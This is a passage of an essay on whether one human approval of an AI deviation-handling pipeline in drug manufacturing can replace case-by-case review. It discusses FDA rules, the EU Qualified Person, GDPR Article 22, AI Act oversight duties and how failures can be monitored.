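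NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts only three earlier FDA warning letters that mention AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that previous letters were about whether an AI product was a medical device. Morgan Lewis concludes from the Purolea letter that human oversight is "non-negotiable". Richardson reads the letter more narrowly. She thinks the FDA has no objection to AI drafting documents and objected here because nobody had reviewed them.

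The regulation behind the finding applies to much more than the case in the letter. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It makes no exception for documents that software drafted. It therefore limits the deviation pipeline's fourth step, which drafts the corrective action. If the draft proposed lowering the isolator's minimum pressure from 10 millibar to 8, the change would need the quality unit's approval, however reliable the pipeline had been.

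The FDA's older rules, in guide 425.500 and paragraph 211.68(c), are more permissive about automation because they concern a different kind of work. A weighing machine carries out a step in a procedure that people have approved, and an error in one weighing usually affects one batch. Purolea's agents wrote the procedures themselves, and an error in a master production record can affect every batch made from it.

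Classifying a deviation is like the weighing machine's work in that the classifier applies approved criteria to one case at a time. But paragraph 211.68(c) does not cover deviation classification, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on the older rules.

### One signature for a whole batch

Even if the pipeline is allowed to close deviations alone, people still have to approve the batch. In the United States, *§ 211.192 Production record review* (eCFR) requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before release. The reviewer would see that the isolator case was closed and labeled "low-risk", and might look no further.

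Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a named individual, the Qualified Person, makes the final decision on each batch and must certify it before the manufacturer releases it for sale. The Qualified Person must personally ensure that the site's licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any additional national requirements, and that a register records the certification.

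The Qualified Person is responsible for another 21 points but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside companies. These points include whether records are complete, whether processes are still in their validated state, and whether investigations have gone far enough to support certification. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system but must have continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded".

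A Qualified Person may certify a batch without watching it being made or reading every test result. The signature covers thousands of actions by other people and machines. This is a useful precedent for approving an AI system, because regulators already accept a signature based on evidence about how well a process works.

Software could gather much of that evidence, but it could not be the Qualified Person. The annex requires someone who has detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for, who can prove continuous training, and whom investigators can identify if the batch is found defective. Drapeau argues that a person who shares work with a model cannot share the signature with it. An investigator can ask the person who signed why they relied on the quality system, and a regulator can hold that person accountable for the answer.

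The signature gives less protection if the signer sees only what the pipeline passes on. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person should consider any deviation that could affect the batch's compliance. If the pipeline passes on only the cases it labels high-risk, the Qualified Person will never see the mislabelled isolator case. The manufacturer could instead list every deviation for the batch, with the original alarm and the production schedule. If it makes 1,000 batches a year, the 10,000 reports average about ten per batch. A Qualified Person could read a list that short and might notice that batch 208 was on the line when the pressure fell.

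### Human involvement in general law

Outside drug manufacturing, European law has the most rules on decisions that machines make alone. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

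The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) describes this as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objects to a European Commission proposal to change that structure. According to its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change.

A deviation report is about a batch rather than a person, so Article 22 would rarely apply to the pipeline. It could apply if the pipeline attributed a deviation to an operator and automatically suspended them. Article 22 would apply directly to a European version of Michigan's fraud system, which would need one of the exceptions to operate without staff.

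The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but it makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt. Because the legislators wrote this check in for one use, they probably did not intend the general duty of oversight to require it everywhere.

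These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

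The original date was 2 August 2026. The deviation pipeline probably belongs to neither group, but Article 14's conditions are a good starting point for deciding who could approve it.

### Approving the system instead of each decision

The argument for letting one approval of the pipeline replace 10,000 approvals a year has four steps:

1. Approving each decision has two purposes: to keep harmful errors rare and to make a particular person answer for the result.
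2. Testing and monitoring can show that harmful errors are rare enough without a reviewer.
3. A person can answer for a system's decisions if they understand its limits, have the authority to stop it, and see its failures.
4. Therefore, if the tests are good enough and such a person approves the system, nobody needs to approve each decision.

The second step depends on the kinds of test the manufacturer has already had to plan. The third depends on the approver, and it is easy to satisfy each of its conditions in the documents without meeting it in practice.

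Purolea's owner could not have meaningfully approved the firm's agents, because nobody there knew what the agents had left out. A competent approver also needs a precise statement of what the system has been shown to do. Drapeau gives the example of a model that can find and summarise past deviations, which is not evidence that it can determine a root cause, even from the same records. Bhandari notes in Pharmaceutical Online that, under draft Annex 22, the process expert who approves the intended use would also approve the acceptance criteria.

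The approver also has to accept some errors in advance. If the pipeline misses 1% of the 200 high-risk reports, the approver is accepting about two dangerous closures a year. Specialists who review cases one at a time also miss some reports, and the manufacturer accepts those misses without having counted them. Approving the pipeline can still feel like a lower standard, because a specialist never knowingly accepts an error when approving a single case. The approval document should include the expected number of errors, so that whoever signs it knows what they are agreeing to.

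Stopping the system safely requires authority over both the pipeline and the batches whose reports it has closed. An IT manager may have only the first. In an American factory, the quality unit is the natural choice to hold both because the rules already give it authority to reject procedures and drug products. Its head's approval of the pipeline would mean little if the head needed the production director's permission to stop it on a busy day.

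**Seeing the failures** is the hardest condition for the manufacturer to meet. Even with the better weekly samples, a rise in the miss rate to 10% could go unnoticed for about five weeks, during which the pipeline would wrongly close about two high-risk reports. The approver cannot prevent harm from a failure they have not seen. It seems fair to judge them on whether the monitoring was adequate and whether they acted on its warnings, while the company is held responsible for the harm. If the approver were personally to blame for every undetected error, careful people would refuse the job.

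Some failures also leave nothing to sample. Purolea's agents never mentioned process validation, so no sample of their documents could have included a mistake about it. The deviation pipeline might likewise lose a report between the factory's reporting form and the pipeline's first step. The approver can detect this by comparing the number of reports staff submitted with the number the pipeline closed or escalated, as long as a separate system counts the submissions.

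### Decisions owed to a person

Some people would reject the argument's first step because they think certain decisions require human judgement whatever the error rate, given what those decisions do to the person concerned. The Michigan claimant whose weekly income did not match her employer's figures was accused of dishonesty. On this view, she was owed a hearing from someone who could understand her explanation, change their mind, and then either take responsibility for the accusation or drop it. Being told that the system was right 99.9% of the time would not have been a substitute for that hearing. GDPR Article 22 is consistent with this view, since none of its exceptions depends on the system's accuracy.

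One reply is that accuracy matters to the accused too. Suppose a system wrongly accuses one in 1,000 honest claimants, and officers working without it wrongly accuse five in 1,000. Among 10,000 honest claimants, a rule that only officers may decide would produce 50 false accusations instead of ten, so requiring human judgement would leave 40 more people wrongly accused.

A second reply is that people can ask for a human to review the decision afterwards, as the GDPR allows in some cases. This puts the burden of requesting a review on the person accused, and many people who received Robodebt letters never responded.

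A better arrangement would let the system clear people by itself but require an officer to hear anyone it flags before they are accused. If officers could drop accusations but not add any, at most ten of the 10,000 honest claimants would be wrongly accused, and all ten would have had a hearing first. Some fraud might escape, and the hearing would protect no one if the officer always agreed with the system. Even so, this arrangement answers most of the objection without giving up the system's accuracy.

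The objection has much less force against the deviation pipeline, because closing a report does not judge anybody. Patients have a right to safe medicine, but it is hard to see why they would also have a right to a specialist's opinion of each pressure drop. If the pipeline missed fewer high-risk reports without a specialist than with one, keeping the specialist's approval on principle would expose patients to more risk. But the pipeline should send a person any report that might lead to an operator's punishment.

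EMA asked its workshop experts whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. If so, adding a human reviewer would not make generative AI acceptable for those decisions, because the reviewer may be unable to tell a wrong output from a right one and the harm may be impossible to undo. One such decision might be whether to release a cell therapy made for a single patient, who may receive it before anyone could discover a mistake.

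EMA also asked whether human oversight would be sufficient for "accuracy, traceability, and accountability". A manufacturer can measure accuracy with tests and provide traceability with logs, but accountability needs a person with the knowledge and authority to answer for the result. That need probably does not prevent an AI system from closing a deviation report without human review, provided that the batch is still on site and a specialist can reopen the case. It is more likely to prevent the system from certifying the batch, which European rules already leave to the Qualified Person.
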